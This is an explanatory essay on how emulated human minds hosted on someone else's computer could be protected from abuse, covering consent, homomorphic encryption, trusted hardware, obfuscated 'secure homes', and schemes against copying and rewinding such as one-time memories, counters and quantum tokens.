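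No host is certain never to abuse its power. Daniel could quarrel with Ruth, or he could die, go bankrupt or have his password stolen, leaving her file with someone who never promised her anything. If the chance of a bad host taking over is 1 percent each year, it is about 33 percent over forty years and 87 percent over two hundred, and an emulation might well live that long. The 1 percent is invented, but any constant risk becomes large over a long enough life. Ruth also can't confirm that Daniel has been kind so far. If he had been copying her every night, questioning the copies and deleting them, her own memories would be exactly the same. So even someone who cares only about actual harm has good reason to want protection beyond Daniel's good character.

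### Consent to a host

Ruth might have agreed to all this. If she was dying and understood the risks, she might have asked for a scan on condition that Daniel would be her host. Chomanski accepts that people may choose to make themselves vulnerable. He suggests that the problem would be easier if the emulation were the same person as the original, who could arrange protection before the scan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia retells Pettit's example of someone who hands over power without being dominated. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them on less than twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can now keep her from drinking, but he does so on her instructions, and she can have the keys back tomorrow. Ruth's consent would work the same way if she could withdraw it. On an ordinary machine, however, Daniel decides whether to honour the withdrawal.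 He could even restore a snapshot of Ruth from the day she agreed, and that Ruth would still consent.

A host that can edit a mind can also produce the consent it wants. *Freedom*, a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of a prisoner who comes to want whatever the warden wants. On Pettit's view, it would be absurd to say that this makes the prisoner free. It would be even more absurd if the warden himself had changed the prisoner's wishes.

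Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma's makers could obtain valid consent from her. The process that shapes her begins before she can agree to anything. Consent has to be informed, but the safety tests depend on deceiving her. She would also be agreeing to serious harm mostly for the benefit of others, and we ask for stronger evidence of consent when someone gives a kidney to a stranger than when they have routine treatment. Her mind also changes so much during the process that her agreement at one stage is weak evidence that she would agree at the next.

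Bradley and Saad raise two objections to the idea that a maker could avoid the problem by creating a mind that wants to serve from the start. They discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft from a thought experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its designers made it long to dive into the Sun for science, and it does so joyfully. Bradley and Saad argue that nobody could give Emma her values ready-made, because they emerge from the training that wrongs her. They also think a person should have the chance to reflect on their values and change them, and someone who took that chance might stop consenting.

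Most of these points don't apply to Ruth, who was a free and informed adult before anyone scanned her. Her consent was real when she gave it. The replies leave open whether she could also give up the right to change her mind. The legal ban on slavery denies biological people that choice, but someone who thinks competent adults may bind themselves completely will not find an answer in Pettit's work. It is also unclear whether an agreement Ruth signed before the scan binds every later copy of her.

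### A check outside the host's will

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, republicans try to make the master "less of a master" rather than a better person, by curbing either his arbitrary power or his subjects' dependence on him. They disagree about what stops power from being arbitrary. Some require only that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. Others say that the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Daniel would meet the looser standard if outsiders enforced known rules against him, and the stricter one if Ruth had a say in those rules or could withdraw his access herself. His promise meets neither standard, because the check must hold even if he changes his mind.

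The check on a host's power must also work when the emulation can't ask for help. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg warned that emulations might have rights but be unable to express their wishes. A court that acts only on complaints couldn't help an emulation whose host had paused it, because the emulation couldn't complain.

Encryption could be a check of this kind, but only if the host doesn't hold the key. If Daniel encrypted Ruth's mind and kept the key himself, she would still depend on his promise not to use it. Inspectors with real powers, or a reliable way for Ruth to leave, would also be enough if they worked even when Daniel objected.

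## How can a mind run on a machine whose owner cannot read it?

In *Security for Mobile Agents* (1996), Farmer, Guttman and Swarup of the MITRE Corporation listed the protections that a program apparently could not have on a machine that the program's owner does not trust. They were writing about mobile agents, which are programs that travel to other people's computers to carry out tasks. Nobody can be sure that the host's software is what it appears to be, because any tool for checking it would run on the same machine. Nobody can make the host run an agent correctly, finish running it or send it on to the right place. The agent's code and data can't stay private, because the host has to read the code to run it. For the same reason, an agent can't carry a key or a credit card number in a form it could use there.

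Farmer and colleagues gave the example of an agent that looks for a cheap flight, first on United Airlines' server and then on American's. American's server can raise the United fares in the agent's memory. It can also move the agent's program counter, which records the next instruction, to the code that books with American. The customer is unlikely to notice, since someone who already knew the cheapest flight would not have sent the agent. The researchers therefore advised owners to have their agents make important decisions on a neutral machine. They also pointed out that an agent can encrypt the information it gathers with its owner's public key, provided it doesn't need that information again before it returns.

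Neither piece of advice helps a digital person much. They make every decision on the host's machine, and if they encrypted their memories this way, they could not recall them until they got home.

### Running a program without reading it

Two years later, Sander and Tschudin (1998) challenged the general belief that only tamper-resistant hardware could keep an agent's computation private, and the doubt that an agent could keep a secret at all. In *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, they argued that the reasoning behind these views contained an error. The 1996 argument has this flaw. The host has to run the agent's code, but it doesn't follow that the host can tell what the code computes.

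The NIST guide to mobile agent security explains the idea with two people called Alex and Barb. Alex has a function f, and Barb has an input x. Alex wants to know f(x) without Barb learning anything about f. So Alex encrypts f into a different function, E(f), and sends Barb a program that computes E(f). Barb runs the program on x and sends back the result, which only Alex can decrypt to get f(x).

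Sander and Tschudin could do this for polynomials, and a small one shows how it can work. Suppose f(x) = 3x² + 5x + 2, and Alex uses encryption that lets anyone add two encrypted numbers to get their encrypted sum. Alex encrypts 3, 5 and 2 separately and sends them to Barb. Barb's x is 4, so x² is 16. Barb adds sixteen copies of the encrypted 3, four of the encrypted 5 and one encrypted 2. The total is an encrypted 70, which is f(4). Barb can see that f is a quadratic, but never learns its coefficients.

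Sander and Tschudin also described how an agent could sign its output on a hostile machine without revealing the signing key, even to someone who inspected the agent.

The method works only if the program's owner alone learns the result and the host learns nothing, a limit that Algesheimer and colleagues identified in *Cryptographic security for mobile code*. But a shopping agent has to tell the seller whether it accepts an offer. If the seller's machine could decrypt that answer by itself, it could still find the agent's top price by resetting the agent after each offer. Algesheimer and colleagues argue that giving the host any output requires somebody to trust a third party at least a little. Others had proposed tamper-proof hardware on every host for this purpose, but *Cryptographic security for mobile code* suggests an independent party that needs only minimal trust.

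A digital person also has to talk to people, sometimes including the host, so someone or something must decrypt what the digital person says. A person outside the machine could hold the key, or it could be stored in a sealed chip or hidden in the program itself.

### A key that someone else holds

Fully homomorphic encryption extends Alex's method by letting anyone multiply encrypted numbers as well as add them. These two operations are enough to build any calculation.

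Suppose that Ruth, the emulation on Daniel's server, has a sister called Clara, who lives elsewhere and holds the secret key. Before Ruth moves in, Clara encrypts Ruth's state and sends it to Daniel, along with evaluation keys that let him compute on it but not read it. Each step of Ruth's life then goes like this:

1. Someone who wants to tell Ruth something encrypts it with Clara's public key and sends it to Daniel.
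2. Daniel's machine applies the update rule F to the encrypted state and the encrypted input.
3. The machine keeps the result, an encrypted S[t+1], for the next step. It also produces an encrypted output, which Daniel forwards to Clara.
4. Clara decrypts the output and passes on what Ruth said.

Ruth's life can continue while Clara is asleep, because only the output needs decrypting. Ruth could even memorise the secret key, and Daniel would not find it by searching her memory. But she couldn't use it to speak to him, since anything she said would still leave the machine encrypted.

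In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) ran a loop of this kind with a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The user sends an encrypted prompt and can then go offline. The server chooses each token under encryption, writes it into the encrypted state and uses the new state to choose the next. It does the same calculation for every token in the vocabulary, so the calculation doesn't reveal which one was chosen. The order of the server's operations and the memory addresses it uses depend only on public facts such as the length of the prompt, so someone watching the machine learns nothing more.

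Each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplication. In Kanpak and Unat's system, a fresh ciphertext can go through 13 multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it by bootstrapping, a slow procedure that restores the capacity without decrypting anything. Since every state of Ruth's mind depends on the one before it, Daniel's machine would have to keep bootstrapping for as long as she lived.

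An emulation would also be harder to encrypt than a language model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) encrypts the user's prompt and everything the model computes from it, but leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unencrypted on the server. In a person who can learn, the strengths of the connections between neurons hold much of their memory. Daniel must not see these strengths, so they must be encrypted too, and his machine would have to multiply encrypted numbers by other encrypted numbers far more often.

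Encryption might change some of Ruth's decisions. Both systems use a scheme called CKKS, which computes with approximate numbers and can't directly perform operations such as division. Programmers replace those operations with polynomials that come close to the right answer within a range chosen in advance. Kanpak and Unat found that when two tokens were almost equally likely, the encrypted model sometimes output the wrong one. Similarly, a neuron very near its threshold might fire in an encrypted emulation but not in an unencrypted one. Extreme brain activity, as in a seizure, might fall outside the chosen range. Other homomorphic schemes compute exactly and would avoid these errors.

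Clara can read Ruth's whole encrypted state if Daniel sends her that instead of just the output. Ruth's privacy therefore depends on Daniel being unable to bribe, threaten, trick or hack Clara. Ruth could reduce the risk by splitting the key among several people, so that nobody can decrypt anything unless most of them agree. Clara would also have to round off or otherwise disguise the raw numbers before she gave Daniel a reply, because an attacker who sees decrypted results from an approximate scheme can sometimes use them to recover the secret key. Kanpak and Unat's user avoids this attack by never sending decrypted results back to the server.

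Even with an honest keyholder, encryption doesn't make Daniel apply the right update rule. Kanpak and Unat's server uses a mask, a readable list of ones and zeros, to write a new token into one part of the encrypted state and leave the rest unchanged. Daniel could use a similar mask to set part of Ruth's brain to zero. He would need to know how the emulation software arranges the numbers, but he wouldn't need to read them. Since anyone can encrypt with a public key, he could also hurt her by encrypting the signals of a burn and feeding them in as input, though he couldn't see her reaction.

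Neither system tries to prevent this kind of attack. Fan and colleagues and Kanpak and Unat all assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the instructions but tries to learn what it can from the data. That assumption may be reasonable when the host is a company that wants to keep its customers, but a kidnapper would have no reason to follow the instructions.

### A key inside a chip

With trusted hardware, Ruth can speak without Clara's help. The manufacturer builds a chip that generates its own pair of keys and never releases the private one. Whoever prepares Ruth's file encrypts it with the chip's public key and sends it to Daniel, who owns the chip but can't decrypt the file. At each step the chip decrypts the state, computes S[t+1] and encrypts the new state before it leaves the chip. It can release Ruth's words unencrypted, or encrypt them for a friend. Because the chip computes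 on unencrypted numbers, it avoids most of the extra computation that homomorphic encryption requires. The chip can also be restricted to running the correct update rule, and can sign an attestation of which program it is running.

This arrangement works only if Daniel cannot corrupt the manufacturer. A dishonest manufacturer could keep copies of the private keys, or vouch for a chip with a hidden way in. Wilhelm and colleagues, who wanted to protect mobile agents with trusted hardware, asked what social or technical reasons anyone could have for trusting a particular party. A manufacturer's reputation is a social reason, and a chip that erases its key when someone opens the case is a technical one. Ruth would need both kinds, because Daniel can try to bribe the manufacturer and can also attack the chip in his basement for as long as he likes.

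A human emulation would probably be far too big to fit on one chip. If its state takes up a petabyte or more, most of it has to be stored encrypted in ordinary memory, and the chip has to fetch it piece by piece. Daniel can't read the pieces, but he may see which ones the chip fetches and when. If it fetched the areas for recognising faces only when Ruth saw someone, he would know when she had a visitor. The chip can prevent this by fetching everything in a fixed order at every step. An emulation that updates all its neurons at each step would mostly do this anyway.

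### A key inside the program

Obfuscation could remove the need for a keyholder or a special chip, because the sealed program carries the key itself.

The formal definition appears in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026). Let C₀ and C₁ be two programs of the same size that always give the same output for the same input, and let iO be the obfuscator. The obfuscated program must always behave exactly like the original. And for any test D that someone could feasibly carry out,

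|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

The left side is the difference between the test's probability of outputting "yes" for one obfuscated program and its probability of doing so for the other. On the right, λ is the security parameter, which the builder raises for more security, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks extremely fast as λ grows.

Obfuscation can hide how a program works, but not what anyone can learn by using it. For example, one program might add 7 to a number and then 5, while another adds 6 and then 6. After obfuscation, nobody can tell them apart, so the 7 and the 5 stay hidden. But anyone can enter 0 and find that the program adds 12.

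The definition does not mention keys, so hiding one takes an extra argument. Suppose a program contains a key, and an equally long program without the key always gives the same outputs. If someone could extract the key from the obfuscated version of the first program, they could tell it apart from the obfuscated version of the second, which the definition rules out. A designer therefore tries to show that such a keyless program exists, or that a series of small changes, which nobody could detect, leads to one. Christiano gives no such proof for his sealed digital person. *Secure homes for digital people* leaves the analysis to the reader as an easy exercise, and immediately warns that such confidence is especially dangerous in cryptography.

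Cryptographers have proposed several obfuscators that might satisfy the definition even against quantum computers. Their security depends on mathematical assumptions that could be false, so Daniel might one day break the seal without corrupting anyone.

Until then, Daniel would want to corrupt the people who prepared the sealed program. They had the key and, unless Ruth did all the work herself, an unprotected copy of her mind. They have to destroy both, but Ruth has only their word that they did, which is the problem Witham raised in 1993. If they did destroy everything, Daniel can only try to influence Ruth herself.

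### The secure home

In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano proposes putting the person inside a comfortable virtual home and obfuscating the two together. Obfuscating the mind alone would not be enough, because Daniel could still torture Ruth by choosing the signals that reached her senses, without reading or changing anything in her brain.

The occupant controls every detail of the home. They decide whether to hear a visitor, and whether the visitor appears as a letter, a voice or a person in the room. The occupant can visit virtual worlds on other people's servers, but they set limits on what they can experience there and can quickly retreat to the home. No one else can tamper with their mental state or simulated body, and they can pause themselves for as long as they like, or permanently. They have private storage and computers, so they can check signatures and hold encrypted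 conversations.

All this would add little to the cost of running the person. Christiano estimates that the home could use terabytes of memory and trillions of operations per second before anyone noticed the extra expense. If the host's machine runs short of resources, the home could negotiate with the outside world or pause until more are available.

The home changes the calculation from S[t] to S[t+1]. The state now has two parts, M for the mind and H for the home, and the mind's update becomes:

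M[t+1] = F(M[t], sense[t])

The signal sense[t] comes from the home. Daniel still chooses input[t], the data that enters his machine, but the home's software receives it as a message instead of passing it to Ruth's nerves as a sensation. If he sends the signals of a burn, the software receives a meaningless message from him and discards it unless Ruth has asked to receive such messages.

### One step inside the home

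Obfuscation works on circuits, which are fixed calculations that take an input, produce an output and stop. A life has no fixed length, so Christiano obfuscates a controller that carries out one step, and the host runs it repeatedly. The controller contains a secret key. Between steps, Daniel's disk holds the controller and Ruth's sealed state, which is an encrypted, signed file.

Suppose that Daniel wants to wish Ruth a happy birthday. He gives the controller the sealed state and his message, and the controller does the following:

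1. It verifies the signature on the sealed state. If the signature is wrong, it stops.
2. It decrypts the state with the secret key, which gives it Ruth's mind and her home as they were at the end of the last step.
3. It advances both by one step. The home's software receives the message and handles it as Ruth has chosen, perhaps by putting a card on her doormat. Ruth's mind receives whatever the home now lets her see and hear.
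4. It encrypts the new state again and signs it.
5. It gives Daniel the new sealed state, together with anything Ruth has decided to send out.

The key and the decrypted state exist only inside the obfuscated calculation. Daniel's processor carries out every operation, but he can't interpret the intermediate numbers. He sees the card go in and perhaps, many steps later, a thank-you note come out.

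If Daniel changes a single bit of the sealed file, the signature no longer matches and the controller rejects the file. He can't sign the altered file himself, because the signing key is inside the controller. He can't combine the first half of Monday's file with the second half of Tuesday's either, since each signature covers a whole state. But the controller would accept Monday's file if he submitted it unaltered, so this design alone does not prevent copying or rewinding.

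Christiano also proposes a faster version that combines obfuscation with homomorphic encryption. Simulating the brain takes most of the computation, and Daniel's machine could do it on encrypted data, outside the obfuscated program. The machine would also have to prove that it had applied the correct update rule. Cryptographers know how to make such proofs much faster to check than the original calculation was to run. A small obfuscated controller would check the proof and decrypt the results, which would do Clara's job and also stop Daniel from substituting a different rule. The proof would have to be secure against a host who can rewind the machine that makes it, but Christiano does not expect this to be a big problem. Because it is no secret that the machine is simulating a brain, engineers could design the encryption for that one task, which may reduce the computation needed.

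In 2021 Christiano guessed that obfuscation would make a program about ten billion times slower, and that homomorphic encryption might eventually make it 100 to 1,000 times slower. He also guessed that a mind protected by the whole scheme might end up running 2 to 10,000 times slower than an unprotected one. In October 2026, Kanpak and Unat's encrypted loop took 544 seconds on a data-centre chip to produce one token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that can generate text on an ordinary laptop faster than most people read.

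### Solitary confinement and company

The home protects Ruth from unwanted sensations, but every message still passes through Daniel's machine. If he sends only threats and lies, she can ignore them, but she is then in solitary confinement, even if the house is comfortable. A pleasant garden might delay the madness that Hanson expected in an upload cut off from the world.

Ruth can pause herself instead. She could tell the home to wake her only when it receives a message with Clara's signature, which Daniel can't forge. But he can refuse to deliver the message, and then she never wakes.

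The home is still useful here because it removes most of the reasons to hold someone captive. A host who wants cheap labour or secrets has to pay for the electricity and gets nothing unless Ruth cooperates, so most such hosts would presumably not run her at all. A host who simply wants her to suffer can no longer cause her pain directly or watch how she feels, but if he knows that she is lonely, that may be enough for him.

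Ruth would be much better off with company. If she and a friend each have a secure home, perhaps on different machines, they can connect their homes through an encrypted call that feels like sitting in the same room. The hosts who carry the call can't listen in. They also can't impersonate the friend, as long as Ruth learned the friend's public key in advance and the friend has kept the private key safe. But a host can cut the connection, so these calls don't help someone whose captor wants them isolated.

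Companions who live inside Ruth's home would not need Daniel's permission to talk to her. But if they are people too, and the home runs them without seals of their own, Ruth becomes their host. She controls every detail of their world, and they can rely only on her good character, as she once relied on Daniel's. She could give each of them a sealed home inside her own, but the slowdowns would multiply. If each layer of encryption made a mind 100 times slower, these companions would run 10,000 times slower than an unprotected person.

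A captive would also have trouble finding companions. Daniel might offer a copy of an old friend, but Ruth would have to wonder where he got it and what he had done to it. She could make a companion by copying herself, if the home allowed it, but that would make a second person captive. It would be safer to choose companions before anyone seals the home. A couple or a family could move in together, with rules in the home's software to prevent any of them from controlling the others.

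### Attacks through the front door

Daniel can't alter the sealed state, but he can send Ruth's home as many messages as he likes. Christiano imagines an attacker who tries trillions of malicious inputs to find one that makes the software do something its programmers never intended. Suppose the program that displays pictures has a bug, and a badly formed picture makes it copy part of the home's memory into a reply. If that memory contains some of Ruth's mind, the controller will send it out with her other mail. The signatures don't prevent this, because they only prove that each state came from the controller, and the controller also signs states it produced from a malicious picture.

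Christiano thinks that with present methods of writing software, this problem would be fatal unless the home were extremely simple. Such a home might have a few rooms and accept only short text messages. Every comfort on Christiano's list, such as lifelike visitors or trips to other people's virtual worlds, requires more code to handle data from strangers, and an attacker could exploit flaws in that code. Christiano expects that in the long run, writing a secure home will probably be easier than making the cryptography fast enough. That is plausible, because programmers could spend years checking a program that never needs to change. But they couldn't easily fix a mistake after sealing the home, since attackers could also use any opening left for repairs.

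Daniel could also try to persuade Ruth to hand over her own code. The cryptography doesn't prevent this, because the home is supposed to send out whatever she wants to send. He might tell her that his company is closing and only an unprotected copy of her file can be saved, or pretend to be a doctor who needs to see her mind to treat a fault in it. She can't check either story from inside the home unless someone she trusts can reach her. If Daniel has years of her letters, he will know which arguments tend to work on her, and he can try them all if he is able to rewind her.

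Christiano suggests that people might not give themselves the ability to inspect their own source code, or might restrict themselves in other ways, but expects that enough persuasion could probably still get them into trouble. Even if Ruth could not reveal her code, she might still be talked into opening a door, trusting a false friend or working for Daniel without pay. The restriction would also prevent her from examining or repairing her own mind, and if something went wrong with it, no one outside could open the file to help her. She could still move to another machine, because anyone who has the sealed file and the controller can run them elsewhere.

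## Can encryption stop a host from copying, rewinding, pausing or deleting a mind?

Encryption alone stops none of these things. Daniel can't read the encrypted file that holds Ruth's mind, but he can copy it to a second machine, along with the controller that runs it. The file's signature is valid on both machines, so both controllers run it. There are now two Ruths, and neither knows about the other. If Daniel keeps Monday's file, he can also bring back Monday's Ruth on Friday.

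Encryption limits what the host gains, since he can't read any copy's thoughts or hurt her through her senses. But he can read whatever she chooses to send out, so he can still interrogate her by rewinding her. *Secure homes for digital people* concedes that no ordinary computer can prevent this.

Homomorphic encryption gives Ruth slightly more protection here, because Daniel needs her sister Clara, the keyholder, to decrypt every reply. Clara could refuse to decrypt more than one answer to the same question. But Daniel might disguise the repetition, and the extra Ruths would exist even if nobody read their answers.

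### Reset attacks and one-time programs

Cryptographers call this kind of rewinding a reset attack. Green (2022), in the blog post *One-Time Programs*, explains it with a document that Alice emails to Bob, locked with a four-digit PIN. Bob could try all 10,000 PINs, so Alice would like to send him a program that checks one guess and then never works again. But Bob can save a copy of his machine before he guesses, then restore it and guess again. Restoring the machine erases any record the program made of the earlier guess.

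A program that works only once is called a one-time program. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed the idea in their 2008 paper *One-Time Programs* and pointed out that software alone can't achieve it, since anyone can copy software and run it again. Alice could make Bob contact her for every guess, but then she has to stay available. Goldwasser and colleagues instead added a very simple device called a one-time memory, which holds two keys. Bob can ask for either key, and the device gives him that one and never releases the other.

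To use these devices, Alice encrypts her program so that running it requires a key for each bit of the input. Each bit has two possible keys, one for a 0 and one for a 1, and she puts each pair in its own one-time memory. To enter 101, Bob reads the "1" key from the first memory, the "0" key from the second and the "1" key from the third. He can't then enter 100, because he can no longer read the "0" key from the third memory.

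Bob can still run the program again on 101. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) compares this to a game that a player can replay with exactly the same moves, but that stops if the player tries a different one. This kind of guarantee would let Daniel repeat Ruth's Tuesday only if she received exactly the same inputs. He would learn nothing new, but if Tuesday was terrible, she might suffer it twice, depending on whether an exact repeat of a conscious computation adds a second experience. An ordinary machine can always repeat a calculation it has already done, so only a chip that ran Ruth's whole mind itself could prevent this.

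Christiano calls the guarantee a right to a single timeline. Nobody should be able to copy Ruth or return her to an earlier state without her permission, but she should be able to permit a copy. He proposes three ways to enforce this.

### A counter in a trusted device

The simplest scheme needs a small device that even its owner can't tamper with. It holds a secret signing key and a counter, k. When someone gives it an input x, it signs the pair (x, k) and raises the counter by one. As an extra check, Ruth's controller runs a step only if the device has signed the input with that step's number.

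Suppose that Ruth has reached step 41. Daniel writes her a letter saying that Clara is in hospital and that he needs Ruth's bank password to pay the bill. The device signs the letter with the number 41, and its counter moves to 42. Ruth reads the letter, gets suspicious and refuses, and her new state has the number 42. Daniel has kept the file from step 41 and would like to try a better letter on a Ruth who isn't suspicious yet. He could attempt this in four ways:

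- He asks the device to sign the better letter. It signs with the number 42, and the controller rejects this because the old file is at step 41.
- He attaches the old signature to the better letter. The signature doesn't match, so the controller rejects it.
- He buys another device and runs its counter up to 41. Ruth's file names the device whose signatures count, and this isn't it.
- He submits the first letter again with its original signature. The controller accepts it, and Ruth refuses in the same words as before.

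The device can sign a hash of the letter instead of reading the whole letter. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from the text. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two letters with the same hash. Signing a hash takes so little computing that a cheap chip could do it.

Clara could also do the device's job from home, if Ruth were willing to wait for her reply every time something new arrived. As Christiano notes, the scheme requires Ruth to trust someone on the outside. But she wouldn't have to trust Clara as much as if Clara held a decryption key. If Daniel bribed Clara to sign two letters for step 41, he could rerun Ruth but couldn't read her mind.

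A blockchain, which is a public record that thousands of computers extend block by block, might replace Clara. Green mentions research that uses blockchains to build one-time programs. One reader of Christiano's proposal suggested that digital people could post a hash of their state to a blockchain and refuse to continue until many new blocks had followed it. If Ruth saw two different posts for step 41, she would know that someone was trying to run her twice. To hide the other post, Daniel would have to forge the later blocks himself. Bitcoin's network produces a block about every ten minutes, so a host with a millionth of its computing power would need about 19 years to forge each one. But Ruth doesn't notice when she is paused, so Daniel could leave her switched off until he had finished.

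Ruth can permit a copy by naming a second device in the copy's file. Ideally the manufacturer has signed that device's public key, so she knows the device isn't fake. She could move to a new host in the same way, by naming the new host's device and retiring the old one. Daniel would still have her old file, but he couldn't show it anything new.

Christiano points out that someone can start life without this guarantee and add it later. Daniel could still rerun any snapshots he had kept from before then, because they don't contain the extra check.

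The counter also adds a way for the mind to die by accident. If Daniel's machine crashes just after the device has signed a letter for step 41, and the signature is lost, nobody can ever run step 41, because the device has moved on to 42 and won't sign for 41 again. A sensible design would store the latest signature on the device so that Daniel can request it again.

### A hundred devices with two secrets each

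A signing device uses its secret key for every signature, and an attacker may work out the key from the power the chip draws or the time it takes. Goldwasser and colleagues designed the one-time memory to avoid this problem. Its only calculation is to check and set a single bit that records whether it has been used. Even if everything the device accesses leaks, the key that nobody requested stays secret, because the device never accesses it.

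Christiano's second scheme uses many devices of this sort. Their manufacturer gives each one a serial number, n, and two secrets, which are the manufacturer's signatures on (n, 0) and (n, 1). Ruth's state always contains the serial numbers of the 100 devices that her next step will need. The step goes like this:

1. Daniel gives the controller a letter for Ruth and the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the following step.
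2. The controller hashes the letter and the new serial numbers together into a string of 100 bits, and shows him the string.
3. Daniel goes through the current 100 devices. Where the string has a 0, he takes that device's "0" secret, and where it has a 1, he takes the "1" secret.
4. The controller checks all 100 secrets against the string, and only then lets Ruth read the letter.

With four devices instead of 100, the first letter might hash to 0110 and the better letter to 0011. Daniel has already taken the secrets for 0110. To run the better letter from the same snapshot, he would also need the "0" secret from the second device and the "1" secret from the fourth, but each device releases only one of its two secrets. A single differing bit is enough to stop him, and two random strings of 100 bits differ in about 50 places, so a second letter would normally require both secrets from about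 50 devices.

Daniel can get around this if he finds two letters with the same hash, because the same 100 secrets then work for both. Christiano mentions this exception, and 100 was presumably just a convenient number. It is too small for a host who chooses the letters. He doesn't have to match one particular string, since any two of his letters will do, and he can vary them endlessly by changing a comma or swapping a serial number. After q attempts with a hash of n bits, his chance of having found a matching pair is roughly:

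1 − e^(−q²/2^(n+1))

For n = 100, this gives a 39 percent chance of a collision after 2^50 attempts (about 1.1 quadrillion) and 86 percent after twice as many. NIST's *Hash Functions* gives the general rule that a hash's strength against such searches, in bits, is half its length.

A search of 2^50 hashes is small by present standards. *Exahash, Zettahash, Yottahash* (2026) puts the world's hashing rate at around 10^21 hashes per second, almost all of it for Bitcoin mining. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026) reports that the Bitcoin network was above that rate again in October 2026. At that rate, 2^50 hashes take about a microsecond. A host with a millionth of that capacity would need about a second.

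With 256 bits, Daniel would need about 2^128 attempts, which would take the whole Bitcoin network about eleven billion years. Someone who expects to live for centuries while computers improve might prefer 384 bits. The controller could also mix a secret from Ruth's sealed state into the hash. Daniel would then have to run the slow controller for every attempt, because he couldn't compute the hashes himself.

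Longer strings use up more devices. If Ruth's home collects her mail and lets it in once a day, at 256 devices per delivery, she needs about 93,000 a year. If something new reaches her every second, she needs about eight billion. Green imagines thousands of one-time memories on a single USB stick, so daily delivery looks practical, but as of 2022 Green knew of nobody who had built the hardware.

Green and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute in hardware that people already use. Phones and cloud backup services contain what Apple calls counter lockboxes, which store a key behind a password and erase it after too many wrong guesses. Suppose Alice puts one secret in a lockbox with the password "0" and another in a lockbox with the password "1", allows one guess at each, and shuffles them. Bob can try "0" on both and will get exactly one secret. If he cheats by trying "0" on one and "1"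 on the other, he gets both secrets half the time. Alice can make cheating very unlikely to work by splitting each secret into 40 pieces and shuffling all 80 lockboxes, since Bob then has to guess every one correctly. At 80 lockboxes for each memory, a single delivery of Ruth's mail would take more than 20,000 lockboxes. Green's team found ways to run a whole one-time program with several thousand at most, which is still a lot for a phone company to provide.

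Daniel also chooses which devices Ruth will use next. If he breaks open 256 of them and extracts both secrets from each, he can give the controller those serial numbers and rerun the following step with any letters he likes. Unless Ruth refuses devices she has used before, he can keep using the broken ones for the rest of her life. So the scheme depends on the security of every device the manufacturer ever makes, even if Ruth's first ones were perfect.

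### A quantum secret

Christiano's third scheme tries to do without a trusted manufacturer. It relies on the fact that no one can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. A quantum computer can hold a superposition, or combination, of two numbers. Measuring the superposition produces one of the numbers and destroys the combination.

In this scheme, Daniel owns a small quantum computer that holds 100 such superpositions. A certain function gives the same result for both numbers in a superposition, and finding both is infeasible. Daniel can measure a superposition to learn one number, but he then loses the other. As long as he hasn't measured it, his computer can prove that it still holds the superposition.

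Ruth's controller has the numbers. Before each step, it sends the quantum computer encrypted instructions that change the old secrets into new ones, and it requires proof that the change can't be undone. Monday's file works only with Monday's secrets, which no longer exist anywhere by Friday. To permit a copy, the controller could have the computer expand the 100 secrets into 400, use up 200 to check that the computer followed the instructions, and give each Ruth 100 of the rest.

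Christiano guesses that this 2021 sketch has "at least 85% odds" of working, but says it would need new ideas and is much less certain to work than the schemes with trusted hardware. An expert would still have to work out the instructions that change the secrets.

Cryptographers have since made progress on similar problems. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (2024) suggests that a small, noisy quantum device could plausibly protect a large program. Ruth needs this because nobody expects to run a whole mind on a quantum computer soon. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Christiano's idea. It describes programs that keep a memory from one step to the next and resist both rewinding and splitting into two versions.

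In this construction, anyone can make a quantum token with a serial number, but nobody can make two with the same number. Each of Ruth's steps would begin with Daniel making a fresh token for the next step. He would then use up the current token to sign his letter together with the fresh token's serial number. The program would check this signature, run the step, and sign Ruth's new encrypted state along with the new serial number. To give the old Ruth a different letter, Daniel would have to reuse a spent token or forge a signature.

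Liu and colleagues also show how to transfer a program to someone else over an ordinary connection. The new holder makes a token and sends its serial number, and the old holder uses up their own token to approve the transfer. Ruth could therefore move from Daniel to another host and know that he couldn't secretly continue a version of her, but he would have to cooperate with the move.

The security proof applies to an idealised setting in which attackers can use certain parts of the program but never examine their code. In practice, obfuscation would have to hide that code, and Liu and colleagues leave a proof for that case to future work. The guarantee also can't cover programs that always give the same answer to the same input, as Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*. An attacker can run the whole program in superposition and read the answer.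 Because the answer was certain, reading it doesn't disturb the quantum state, so the attacker can run the calculation backwards, recover the unused token and use it on a different input.

Adding randomness to Ruth's answers may not protect her. An interrogator who checks only whether she has said the password will nearly always find that she hasn't, and reading a nearly certain result disturbs the calculation very little. Her main protection is her size, because Daniel would have to run her entire mind and home in superposition to rewind her like this. Christiano accepts that his scheme fails against anyone who can do that, and expects quantum computers with quadrillions of quantum bits to exist eventually. Ruth could at least protect her past by having the quantum computer destroy and replace its secret from time to time, so that her older snapshots stay useless.

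Like the counter, the quantum secret protects Ruth only once she has set it up. Someone with an earlier snapshot could make many copies and set up a separate secret for each. Every new letter would also have to wait for the quantum computer, which might be far away.

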